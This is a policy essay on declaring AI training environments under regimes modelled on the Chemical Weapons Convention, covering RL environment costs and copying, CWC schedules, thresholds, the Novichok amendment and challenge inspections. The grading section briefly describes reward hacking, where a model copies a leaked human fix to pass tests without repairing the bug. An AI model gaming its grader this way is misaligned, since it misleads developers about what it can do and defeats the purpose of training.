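# Declaration regimes for controlled items as precedents for listing AI training environments

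## What a training environment is and what it would mean to declare one

Under a declaration regime, a government or treaty body names certain items and requires anyone who makes, holds or trades them to report that they do. Such regimes exist for toxic chemicals, nuclear material and some kinds of software, and many include a way to check the reports. Since 2020, governments have begun to write similar rules for AI software.

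A regulator might add training environments to the items that must be declared. A training environment is the software in which an AI model acts while it learns by trial and error. The idea follows from proposals that would let developers build AI tools, which carry out a bounded request, but not autonomous agents, which pursue goals over many steps on their own. Enforcing that distinction requires finding out what kind of training a model went through, and the environments are probably the most direct record of it.

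As of December 2026, no known law or treaty lists training environments among the items that must be declared. No known published proposal contains a worked-out list either, though this is less certain because a policy paper or stalled bill is easy to miss. The case for declaring environments therefore rests on precedent. It depends on how governments built regimes for other items, how well those regimes worked, and how closely this kind of software resembles the items they covered.

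### How a model learns from a coding task

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to score higher. The grader is code or a second model. The training environment consists of the tasks, the grader, the tools and a simulated or real workspace.

A training environment can be built from a bug in an open-source program. Someone copies the program's repository (the folder that holds its code and the history of changes) as it was just before a human programmer fixed the bug, and packs it into a container, a bundle of files and software that runs the same way on any suitable machine. The model receives a written description of the bug and a terminal, a text window for typing commands. It reads files, runs the program, edits the code and at some point stops. The grader then runs a test suite, which includes tests that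 failed before the edit and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. The attempt scores 1 if all of these tests pass and 0 otherwise.

A single attempt teaches the model very little, so the training software runs the same task many times and shifts the model towards whatever the successful attempts did. Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, says in its essay *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was trained with 64 attempts per task. If the attempts all fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing because there are no successes and failures to compare. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Several said that a useful task needs a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, and one suggested dropping a task once the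 model solves it about 70 percent of the time.

The grader matters as much as the workspace, because the model learns whatever earns the score. If the frozen repository still contains later changes, a model can look up the human fix, copy it and score 1 without repairing anything. People in the field call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to it as their main test of quality. Grading errors are also common without reward hacking. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's technical report on the model of that name, warns that tests may not check all the behaviour a task requires, and describes audits of the graders before and during training.

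Training environments also cover work other than coding. Barber and Denain describe working copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, with tasks such as finding the cheapest listing for given dates or building a pivot table. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that Plato, a San Francisco startup, pays professionals to recreate their own jobs in customer support, accounting or healthcare administration as simulations.

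### Why a regulator might want to know

AI rules that require developers to report numbers tend to require training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, expressed in FLOP. Compute measures only the amount of training. Two developers could report the same figure even if one used it on mathematics questions with checkable answers, which need no tools and hardly any environment, and the other on thousands of tasks that require the model to use a terminal, an inbox and an accounts system. Only the second developer did agentic training, which means training a model to pursue goals over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. A declaration of environments would distinguish the two cases, and could do so before the model was finished if the environments were built in advance.

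One objection is that an environment alone does not determine which kind of system it will produce. The bug-fixing task above could train an assistant that a programmer supervises line by line, or an agent that nobody supervises. Environments are also dual-use, meaning that they have both permitted and dangerous uses, in a second way, because laboratories use them to test finished models as well as to train models. One startup employee told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumbered requests for tests by perhaps 10 or 20 to one, but a founder in the same business said that sellers often cannot tell what a buyer does with an environment. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) describes environments that are used for deployment as well as training.

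A developer could also keep reinforcement learning out of the final training. Laboratories already record successful attempts at tasks and train models to imitate them, and a model trained that way may never have acted in an environment itself. A model's abilities also extend beyond the tasks it practised. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on environments that a model writes for itself, cites several studies in which training across many varied environments improved performance more generally. A list of environments is therefore good evidence of what a developer was aiming at and weaker evidence of what the model can do, though it is still much more informative than a compute figure.

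### Cost, copying and revision

Environments made by hand are moderately expensive, but a small company can afford them. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported a typical price of about $20,000 for a replica of one website, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. Individual tasks mostly sell for $200 to $2,000, and rarely for as much as $20,000.

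Language models can produce training environments at very low cost. In *Envs-FORGE*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 100 existing terminal tasks, including each task's instruction, data files, reference solution, tests and container. They kept a rewritten task only if its reference solution passed the new tests. Each method they compared used 2.27 to 2.88 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) to produce 100 working environments, or roughly 23,000 to 29,000 tokens per environment. At $15 per million tokens, the price Mechanize assumes in its calculations, that comes to less than 50 cents per environment, excluding the original tasks and the computing needed to run the containers. Training on the 100 inexpensive environments from the best method still raised the score of an open 35-billion-parameter model from 40.0 to 49.2 percent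 on a benchmark of terminal tasks.

Larger developers have automated the work too. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from another developer, describes a pipeline that collects real bug reports with their fixes, works out how to install each program, generates the test commands and sorts the tests into the two groups described above. The pipeline in *MiMo-V2.6* can also work without a bug report by having a language model write one from the fix, under instructions not to reveal the solution. Another method in *MiMo-V2.6* needs only a repository with some functionality to reproduce, which makes most public code potential raw material.

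Cheap tasks can be poor ones. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain about a large supply of useless, buggy website clones, and Mechanize argues that poor tasks waste the computing used to run them. It calculates that 64 attempts at a task, at 500,000 tokens each and $15 per million tokens, cost $480, or $2,400 in total if a laboratory reuses the task five times. Mechanize has an obvious interest in concluding that laboratories should pay more for tasks, but its calculation suggests that running a task often costs more than buying it, which makes the environment the less conspicuous of the two purchases.

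Copying an environment is easier still, because it is a set of files. Vendors sell the same environment to several laboratories unless a buyer pays for exclusivity, which two founders said raises the price to about four to five times as much. Many environments are free. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reported that the company, which runs a public hub, had gathered more than 400 environments and tests in two months through bounties and a residency programme. By May 2026 its product page, *Own Your Intelligence*, advertised more than 2,500. Prime Intellect used many of the crowdsourced environments to train its own model, INTELLECT-3. Meta and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, opened another hub in October 2025. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* documentation lists Nvidia, Microsoft and the environment sellers Mercor and Fleet AI among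 the members of its technical committee.

Revision may be the hardest of these properties for a regulator to handle. Wu and colleagues' system measures how often the current model solves each task, then makes the task harder, easier or different to keep the success rate near one half, so the environment changes as the model improves. *SPADE* goes further and trains a second model, the designer, alongside the learner. The designer writes complete environments as Python programs during the run and adapts them to what the learner can almost do. A developer working this way could not list its environments before training began, because most of them would not yet exist.

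Even counting environments is difficult because people use the term differently. Barber and Denain found that some people use it for one container with one task, and others for a collection of containers with many tasks. An Excel clone might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment usually holds one. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one design that uses a standard operating system as the workspace for every task. Millions of people use such systems, so only the tasks and the grader distinguish this one as a training environment.

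### What laboratories spend

Writing about this market often cites a $1 billion figure for Anthropic's spending on environments. The figure comes from a September 2025 report in The Information, a technology-business publication, on how Anthropic and OpenAI were teaching models to use office software. According to Barber and Denain, the report said Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments during the following year. Later accounts differ. *Office AI*, published by the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, gives the figure as "up to" $1 billion and attributes it to rumour. *RL environments for agentic AI* (Fehler, 2026), a guide published by the data vendor Prolific, says Anthropic is planning to spend more than $1 billion. Neither a discussion nor a plan is evidence that Anthropic spent the money.

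The investment firm Wing gives a far lower estimate. Its *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending with vendors of coding and computer-use environments in the tens of millions of dollars a year, though it still calls Anthropic the largest buyer. Wing's figure excludes environments that Anthropic builds itself and those for other domains, which explains part of the difference. But Anthropic would have to do a lot of in-house work to account for a gap of more than tenfold, so the billion-dollar figure is best read as an ambition.

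ForkLog's retelling of the same reporting gives OpenAI's spending as about $1 billion in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030, but these figures cover human experts as well as environments. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of website replicas, which at $20,000 each would total between $2 million and $20 million.

Sellers' revenues are closer to hard evidence. Fleet's annualized revenue rose from $1 million in late 2025 to more than $60 million in the spring of 2026, a person with knowledge of its fundraising told The Information. Fleet calculates that figure by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so it took in about $15 million that quarter. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from makers of AI models, according to documents seen by The Information. That total includes all kinds of training data. Stanciuc reported that another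 supplier, micro1, said in October 2026 that it would spend $1 billion on company data to build practice environments.

Spending on training environments is small next to spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 environment vendors, few enough for a regulator to ask each for its sales records. Those records would give only a partial view, because laboratories also do some of the work in-house, and one founder told Barber and Denain that they were moving substantially more of it there.

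### The vocabulary of declaration

An invented rule can illustrate the terms that regulators use for chemicals, reactors and software. Suppose a regulator publishes a control list, an official list of items that triggers a duty to declare, seek a licence or accept inspection. (The Chemical Weapons Convention has three such lists of chemicals, called schedules.) One entry covers environments in which a model operates a terminal for more than 100 steps without human approval. The regulator sets a threshold of 1,000 tasks; a threshold is the quantity or performance level above which the duty begins. A laboratory above the threshold must file a declaration, a formal statement to the regulator of which listed items or activities it has. One such laboratory declares 4,000 coding tasks and 30 office simulations.

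The regulator must now establish whether the declaration is correct, meaning that the 4,000 tasks and 30 simulations are what the laboratory says they are, and whether it is complete, meaning that the laboratory declared everything it had to. An inspector can test correctness by opening a sample of the containers. Completeness is much harder to establish, because the regulator needs some confidence that no further environments exist on any server or under any name, and anyone can copy the files in minutes.

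A routine inspection is a scheduled or randomly selected visit to a declared site to check its declaration. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not, at another state's request. Challenge inspections are a treaty mechanism; a national regulator that suspected a violation would use its own search powers.

Either kind of visit would bring inspectors close to trade secrets. Barber and Denain write that laboratories build environments themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and the premium on exclusive contracts suggests the same concern. Older regimes protect such secrets through managed access, rules that let inspectors answer their question while the host shields unrelated information. A laboratory might, for instance, show what a grader rewards but conceal the customer records that fill the simulated office.

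Lists of named items go out of date, and no list could keep up with a designer model that writes new environments every hour. The usual remedy is a purpose clause, which covers an item because of its intended use, even if it is not on any list. Such a clause might cover any software intended for training a model to act on its own. But the authority must then show what the developer intended, which is difficult when the same container is also used for testing.

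A public-domain exemption removes published software or technology from control. Such an exemption would leave the thousands of environments on public hubs outside the rule, but a laboratory might then avoid declaring its own environments by publishing them. Without it, a student who downloads enough free coding tasks to cross the threshold would have to file a declaration with the regulator.

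## How the Chemical Weapons Convention decides what must be declared

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its 193 member states send their declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The negotiators had to cover substances that mostly have ordinary uses and that chemists can easily modify, and training environments pose roughly the same difficulty. To handle this, they kept the ban separate from the lists of chemicals that must be declared.

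### A ban by purpose

The ban depends on what a chemical is intended for, a rule diplomats call the general-purpose criterion. Article II of the Convention defines every toxic chemical, and every precursor used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. A toxic chemical is one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

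Under the Convention, phosgene, a gas that killed many soldiers in the First World War, is lawful in a plastics factory but is a weapon in an artillery shell. The condition on types and quantities matters because it gives inspectors something to measure. A laboratory with two grams of nerve agent may well be testing gas masks, but 200 kilograms would be hard to explain that way.

Under the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the three schedules identify chemicals for verification but do not define chemical weapons. The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in secret, were not on any schedule until 2020, but using one to poison someone already violated the treaty, as Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) point out in *Updating the CWC*. The OPCW lacked information about the agents while they were unlisted, because no state had to report making them and inspectors had no routine reason to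 look for them.

### How a chemical gets onto a schedule

Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, VX and the sulphur mustards. A chemical is a candidate if a state has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon. It is also a candidate if it closely resembles a listed agent in structure and likely effects, if it is toxic enough to serve as a weapon, or if one further production step would turn it into a Schedule 1 agent.

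Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Many are precursors, such as thiodiglycol, which can be used to make mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have been or could be used as weapons, or to make them, but that industry may produce in bulk. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide are in Schedule 3, which has the lightest rules of the three schedules, although both have been used as weapons.

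The criteria balance a chemical's danger against the burden on legitimate trade. The treaty only requires members to take the criteria into account, so members can argue over them, as Russia and others did in 2019.

### One entry, thousands of molecules

Many entries describe a family of molecules by their shared structure. The first entry in the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention Schedule 1 Chemicals* works like a template with two blanks. The fixed part is a phosphorus atom bonded to a fluorine atom. The first blank takes a small carbon group (methyl, ethyl or either form of propyl) attached directly to the phosphorus. The second takes any simple chain or ring of up to ten carbon atoms, attached through an oxygen atom. Methyl in the first blank and isopropyl in the second give sarin. Replacing isopropyl with a larger group, pinacolyl, gives soman.

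There are 879 straight or branched chains with up to ten carbon atoms, so with four choices for the first blank the entry covers 3,516 compounds, not counting those with rings. By comparison, member states declared a total of 2,236 scheduled chemicals between 1997 and the end of 2023, according to India's National Authority CWC on its page for the *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024). Nobody has ever reported making most of the chemicals the schedules cover. Under the Annex, every combination of the groups in an entry counts as listed unless the entry exempts it, so swapping one of those carbon groups for another does not take a compound off the list.

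Broad entries also cover some harmless products, which the negotiators exempted individually. One Schedule 2 entry covers almost any chemical with a phosphorus atom bonded to one methyl, ethyl or propyl group and to no other carbon atoms, but exempts fonofos, an insecticide. Another covers a family of amino alcohols and exempts two of them by name. Schedule 3 lists 17 individual chemicals and no families.

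A drafter could also describe training environments by their components instead of their names. Such a description would be harder to apply than a chemical one, because two engineers might disagree in good faith about whether a piece of software is a simulated office, while any competent laboratory can confirm a molecule's structure.

### The thresholds

The treaty's Verification Annex sets the quantities that trigger a duty to declare. For Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, these are yearly amounts that apply to plant sites.

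| Chemicals | Declaration | Routine inspection | Notice and maximum length of visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any amount at a state's main facility or for protective work; above 100 g a year at other research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | Every declared facility | Set by risk and by an agreement for each facility |
| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk (only BZ, an incapacitating agent) | Above 1 kg | Above 10 kg | 48 hours' notice, 96 hours |
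| Other Schedule 2A toxic chemicals | Above 100 kg | Above 1 tonne | 48 hours' notice, 96 hours |
| Schedule 2B precursors | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes | 48 hours' notice, 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | 120 hours' notice, 24 hours |
| Unlisted organic chemicals, all together | Above 200 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | 120 hours' notice, 24 hours |
| One unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | 120 hours' notice, 24 hours |

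Schedule 1 has ceilings as well as thresholds. Under *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It must make most of them at a single small-scale facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres and the production lines may not run continuously. An inspector can measure a vessel more easily than work out how much somebody made in it. Other approved facilities may make up to 10 kilograms a year.

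Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine do not have to declare them. This leaves a gap, because 100 grams of a nerve agent contains thousands of lethal doses, but closing it would have required registering a lot of ordinary medical research.

The last two rows of the table apply to chemicals on no list and are perhaps the most unusual part of the regime. They cover plants based on what the plants could make. The same site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX* requires a state to list plants that make organic chemicals in bulk, except those that make only explosives or hydrocarbons. The threshold is lower for plants making chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, VX contains phosphorus and sulphur, and mustard gas contains sulphur, so a factory that handles these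 elements has some of the equipment and experience needed to make weapons.

The Convention requires less detail for chemicals that pose less risk. For Schedule 2 chemicals, *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, requires a state to declare the building, the chemical, the amount, the plant's capacity and the purpose, including whether the product stays on site, goes to another company or leaves the country. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the state gives the amount only as a range, such as 30 to 200 tonnes. For unlisted chemicals, the state gives the site's address, its main activities, the approximate number of plants and a range for the amount, but need not name the chemicals.

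### One plant, four answers

Suppose that in one year a company with a single site makes 8 tonnes of thiodiglycol, 150 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride, 90 tonnes of an unlisted pesticide ingredient that contains fluorine, and 60 grams of sarin for medical research.

The company must declare three activities and can expect no routine inspections. Thiodiglycol is a Schedule 2B precursor, so 8 tonnes is enough to require a declaration but not routine inspection. Phosphorus trichloride is in Schedule 3, and 150 tonnes also falls between the declaration and inspection thresholds. The pesticide ingredient exceeds the 30-tonne declaration threshold for fluorine compounds but not the 200-tonne inspection threshold. The sarin, by far the most dangerous item on the site, needs no declaration under the treaty because there is less than 100 grams of it, though national law may require a licence.

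The next year it plans to make 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol. Its government must tell the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins, or at least five days before the extra production starts if the company decides later. The site is now open to inspection, and a team can arrive on 48 hours' notice and stay for up to 96 hours. It examines the thiodiglycol plant and its records, checks that none of the product has gone to a prohibited use, and takes samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals. If the team asks to see the pesticide plant, access follows the site's agreement with the OPCW, or the managed access rules if there is no agreement.

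If production then falls back to 8 tonnes, the site stays open to inspection for three more years, because the Schedule 2 rules cover the previous three calendar years. The Schedule 3 rules, in *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, cover only the previous year.

### Mixtures

Weight thresholds don't settle how to treat diluted chemicals. A drum of solvent with a trace of a listed chemical is harmless, but a company could hide a useful quantity of it in a large volume of something else. The treaty left this issue to later guidelines, which were to depend on how easily someone could recover the chemical and how much of it there was.

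Agreement on low concentration limits took a long time. The OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations* (2000) covered Schedule 2B and Schedule 3 chemicals, for which Britain uses a limit of 30 percent. The OPCW did not settle the limits for the more toxic Schedule 2A chemicals until its *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* (2009), although its scientific advisers had given their technical views in 2001. Under the 2009 decision, nobody has to declare a mixture with 1 percent or less of such a chemical. Between 1 and 10 percent, a declaration is due only if the yearly amount of the chemical reaches the inspection threshold. Above 10 percent, the normal rules apply.

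States do not all apply the 2009 decision in the same way. For example, a plant that makes 5 tonnes a year of a mixture containing 8 percent PFIB, a toxic Schedule 2A gas, makes 400 kilograms of PFIB. The decision requires no declaration because this is below the one-tonne inspection threshold. Under the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025), a British plant would have to declare it, because Britain applies the ordinary 100-kilogram threshold at concentrations of 1 percent or more. Other governments had not put the decision into national law. In July 2025, nearly 16 years after the decision, the OPCW was still asking members, in its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025), whether they had done so.

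### Staying just below the line

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. A company that makes 29 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical can legally skip the site declaration, and it may only want to avoid paperwork. The harder cases are those in which a company splits its production to stay below the threshold.

The British guidance gives the example of a site where three plants expect to make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes of the same Schedule 3 chemical. No plant reaches the 30-tonne threshold, but Britain adds their output together, for a total of 40 tonnes, and requires a declaration for each plant. The United States adds up only plants that each made more than 30 tonnes (eCFR, the online federal code), so the same site would declare nothing there. The treaty refers to sites with "one or more plants" above the threshold, which fits the American reading better. Neither country adds up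 separate sites, so a company that makes 29 tonnes at each of two addresses doesn't have to declare in either country.

National totals partly fill the gap. Each state must also report the total amount of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it made, imported and exported, and break down the trade by country. Britain collects figures for these totals from organisations of any size. According to the UK government, supplying them does not automatically open an organisation to inspection. The OPCW can therefore see when a country makes far more of a chemical than its declared sites account for, but not where the rest is made.

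Splitting production between plants is a tolerable problem for chemicals because a second plant costs money, takes time to build and is hard to hide. Under the invented rule with a threshold of 1,000 tasks, a laboratory could take an afternoon to put 950 coding tasks in each of two subsidiaries, keeping both below the threshold.

### The first amendment, after 22 years

The schedules did not change in substance between 1997 and 2019, and they omitted the Novichok agents from the start. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Western governments knew about these agents by the 1990s but deliberately kept them out of the negotiations, because raising them could have exposed intelligence sources and taught other states about a new class of nerve agents. Proliferators can learn from a public list what to look for. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published the structures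 in a book that Costanzi and Koblentz date to 2009, but the schedules stayed the same for another decade.

On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. In June, Dawn Sturgess was fatally poisoned in nearby Amesbury by the same chemical, which was in a discarded perfume bottle. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. OPCW teams took samples and confirmed the identity of the chemical.

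The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two new family entries on 16 October 2018 (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). Under the treaty's simplified procedure for such changes, the OPCW's Director-General evaluates the proposal, the Executive Council makes a recommendation, and the change goes through if no member objects within 90 days. The Council recommended the proposal in January 2019, but Russia objected in April, which sent the matter to the annual conference of all members.

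Russia made its own five-part proposal. Two parts covered some of the same Novichoks more narrowly, a third added one more Novichok, and a fourth added carbamates, a chemically unrelated class of nerve agents that the United States had researched during the Cold War. The fifth covered a group of chemicals that some sources had described as alternative structures for Novichoks, but the OPCW's staff concluded that the group did not meet the Schedule 1 criteria. Russia offered to merge the two proposals, but the other proposal's three sponsors refused. Russia dropped the fifth part in September, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the formal notice to members, as the OPCW (2019) had announced.

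That was almost 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack in Salisbury. This is fairly quick for a treaty with 193 members, two of which were accusing each other over the attack.

The first Novichok family in the new entries has four positions that can vary, most of them across groups of up to ten carbon atoms, so it covers billions of possible compounds. Almost none of them has ever existed, and the example in the decision has no registry number. The extra Novichok from the Russian proposal, however, was listed as a single compound. Costanzi and Koblentz warned that proliferators could develop close relatives of it, and that the schedules still lacked a further Novichok family from Mirzayanov's book. In August 2020, two months after the amendment took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that appears to have belonged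 to the branch the schedules still mostly left out.

The amendment was also not retroactive, so states did not have to declare facilities that they had already dismantled. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet chemists, the Novichok work began. If the buildings were gone by June 2020, Russia did not have to declare them under the new entries.

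Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, concludes that lists are inherently limited as a way to carry out a general ban, and recommends that members reaffirm the general-purpose criterion. Kelle worked at the OPCW during most of these events. The Salisbury attack supports the argument, since the criterion covered it on the day it happened, but the list did not cover the nerve agent until more than two years later.

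### Who files, and who gets a visit

States must declare the previous year's activities within 90 days of the year's end. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) reports that 66 states had declared relevant activities for 2025 by the deadline of 31 March 2026, and six more had filed nil declarations, which report that there was nothing to declare. In its nearly complete count for 2024, 69 states with declarable activities filed on time and 21 filed late, so almost a quarter missed the deadline.

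Most of that lateness is not alarming. Six of the 21 states, including Belgium, Ireland and Singapore, were no more than a week late, though Kuwait was almost a year late. Declarations of planned activity are more often on time, probably because they come from fewer states with larger chemical industries. The OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities* (2025) lists 38 states that met the 1 November 2025 deadline for Schedules 2 and 3. The two late states with activities to declare, Belgium and Türkiye, filed within four days of the deadline.

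By March 2026, 101 of the 193 member states had filed declarations for 2024, including 11 nil declarations. Many of the other 92 presumably have no industry that crosses a threshold, but a state may also have filed nothing because no official has checked. The count alone does not distinguish between these cases.

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year. It appears to have planned 200 in each of 2024 and 2025. It chooses Schedule 3 sites and unlisted-chemical sites at random, with weights for geography and for what it knows about each site. For these two categories combined, the treaty limits a state to three inspections a year plus 5 percent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A state reaches that maximum at 340 sites, so one with 2,000 sites would receive at most 20 inspections, or one for every hundred sites.

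The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records that one organisation in Britain declared Schedule 1 activity, nine declared Schedule 2, none declared Schedule 3 and 66 declared unlisted organic chemicals. Another 253 supplied figures for the national totals. It is a criminal offence in Britain to fail to return a form without a reasonable excuse or to knowingly give false information.

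Britain received five routine inspections in 2025, all of which ended without unresolved issues. Three were at makers of unlisted chemicals, and inspectors took and analysed samples at one of them. The other two were at the Schedule 1 facility and the store of old chemical weapons at Porton Down, a military laboratory. If each of the 66 organisations that make unlisted chemicals runs one site, the cap on visits to those sites was six for the year, and at three visits a year each site would be inspected once every 22 years on average. Britain received six such visits in 2024, a rate that would shorten the interval to 11 years.

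Plants in the unlisted category have become the main focus of inspections in Britain since the treaty took effect in 1997. Inspectors visited none of them before 2003, partly because the treaty delayed such visits until its fourth year in force. By the end of 2025 they had made 93 of these visits, compared with 48 for Schedule 2 and eight for Schedule 3. On each visit, inspectors aim specifically to confirm that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. They can do this only at sites that Britain has declared, and the treaty relies on challenge inspections for all other sites.

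## Inspecting what was not declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls the right to demand a challenge inspection of another member the most significant aspect of the Chemical Weapons Convention. No member is known to have used it. Most experience of finding undeclared weapons comes from Syria, where the OPCW has relied on powers other than challenge inspection.

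### How a request becomes an inspection

Article IX of the treaty gives members the right to a challenge inspection. Members should try consultation first where possible, but they are not obliged to (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). Part X of the Verification Annex sets the deadlines (*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, same site). The annexes are as binding on members as the articles (*Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, same site).

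The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It must specify the host country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the rule it thinks the host is breaking and the information behind its suspicion. It can give the exact location later, provided the Director-General can pass it to the host at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

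The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection; otherwise it goes ahead. The Council can stop it only if three quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state may vote.

The remaining deadlines mostly run from the team's arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport.

| Time | What must happen by then |
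|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The host learns the location of the site |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours | The host brings the team to the perimeter |
| 108 hours | The host lets the team inside |
| 84 hours of inspection | The team finishes, unless the host agrees to an extension |

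The gap between hour 36 and hour 108 leaves time to negotiate the perimeter. If the two sides cannot agree at the airport, they have another 72 hours to negotiate at the site. If they still disagree, the host's perimeter is used. But that perimeter must contain the whole area that the accuser requested, and the host must give access within it by hour 108 in any case. The host can therefore delay the team and keep it at a distance, but cannot exclude a suspicious building by changing the perimeter.

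Declared weapons sites and most declared industrial plants have a faster timetable. The team reaches the perimeter within 24 hours, and at these plants the briefing before entry may last no more than three hours. Plants declared only because they make unlisted chemicals get the slower timetable.

A host that uses all the time allowed has five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. That is long enough to move a lot of equipment, so the inspectors watch the exits while they wait. They photograph and log departing vehicles and may search them, within limits, but people leaving the site and their private cars are exempt from inspection. Inspectors may also take air, soil, wipe and effluent samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter.

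These precautions make sense for drums and reaction vessels but would do very little for training environments, because an employee could carry thousands of environments out on a portable drive or delete them remotely before the inspectors arrived.

The team sends the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base, and the host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection. The Council then considers whether the host violated the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it must consider making the accuser pay some of the cost.

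### What the host may hide

Managed access applies inside the perimeter. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional protections for property or against searches. It may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit how many buildings the inspectors enter, while letting them choose which ones. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

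If the host withholds an item from inspectors, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the item is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host may limit access to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation.

The host may also limit sample analysis to the presence or absence of scheduled chemicals and the substances they break down into. Before the schedules included the Novichok agents, a host could have used this rule to stop inspectors from testing for them.

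Managed access works for chemicals partly because inspectors can often tell from a covered object's size and shape that it is not a reactor. They cannot learn anything about the files on a computer that the host has logged off. A regulator could apply the principle of managed access to training environments, but several of the standard techniques would keep inspectors from seeing the evidence as well as the secrets.

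Britain ran practice challenge inspections at its own military sites while the treaty was still under negotiation, and the OPCW and various members have held exercises since. The British trials suggested that a well-prepared host could admit inspectors even to very sensitive buildings without revealing much secret information. They are weaker evidence that inspectors would detect cheating, since the host of an exercise wants it to succeed.

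### American limits

The United States wrote further limits into its own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the President refuse an inspection of any American facility on the ground that it may threaten national security interests. The treaty has no such exception. Article IX obliges every member to permit challenge inspections, and it protects secrets through managed access, which applies once the inspectors are on site.

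The Act also forbids sending samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. This probably does little practical harm, because the United States has laboratories that meet the OPCW's standards. But a chemical analysis is meant to convince other governments, and some of them would doubt a result from a laboratory in the accused country.

When the Senate approved the treaty, it added a condition that officials must obtain a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, before a challenge inspection if the site's owner refuses entry. This condition fits the treaty better, since Part X allows for constitutional rules on searches.

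An AI developer would have a stronger case than a chemical company for refusing to let inspectors take samples away, because a copy of a training environment is the complete product and anyone who has it can use it. By contrast, a few milligrams of residue can show that a nerve agent was present without revealing how it was made.

### Why nobody has asked

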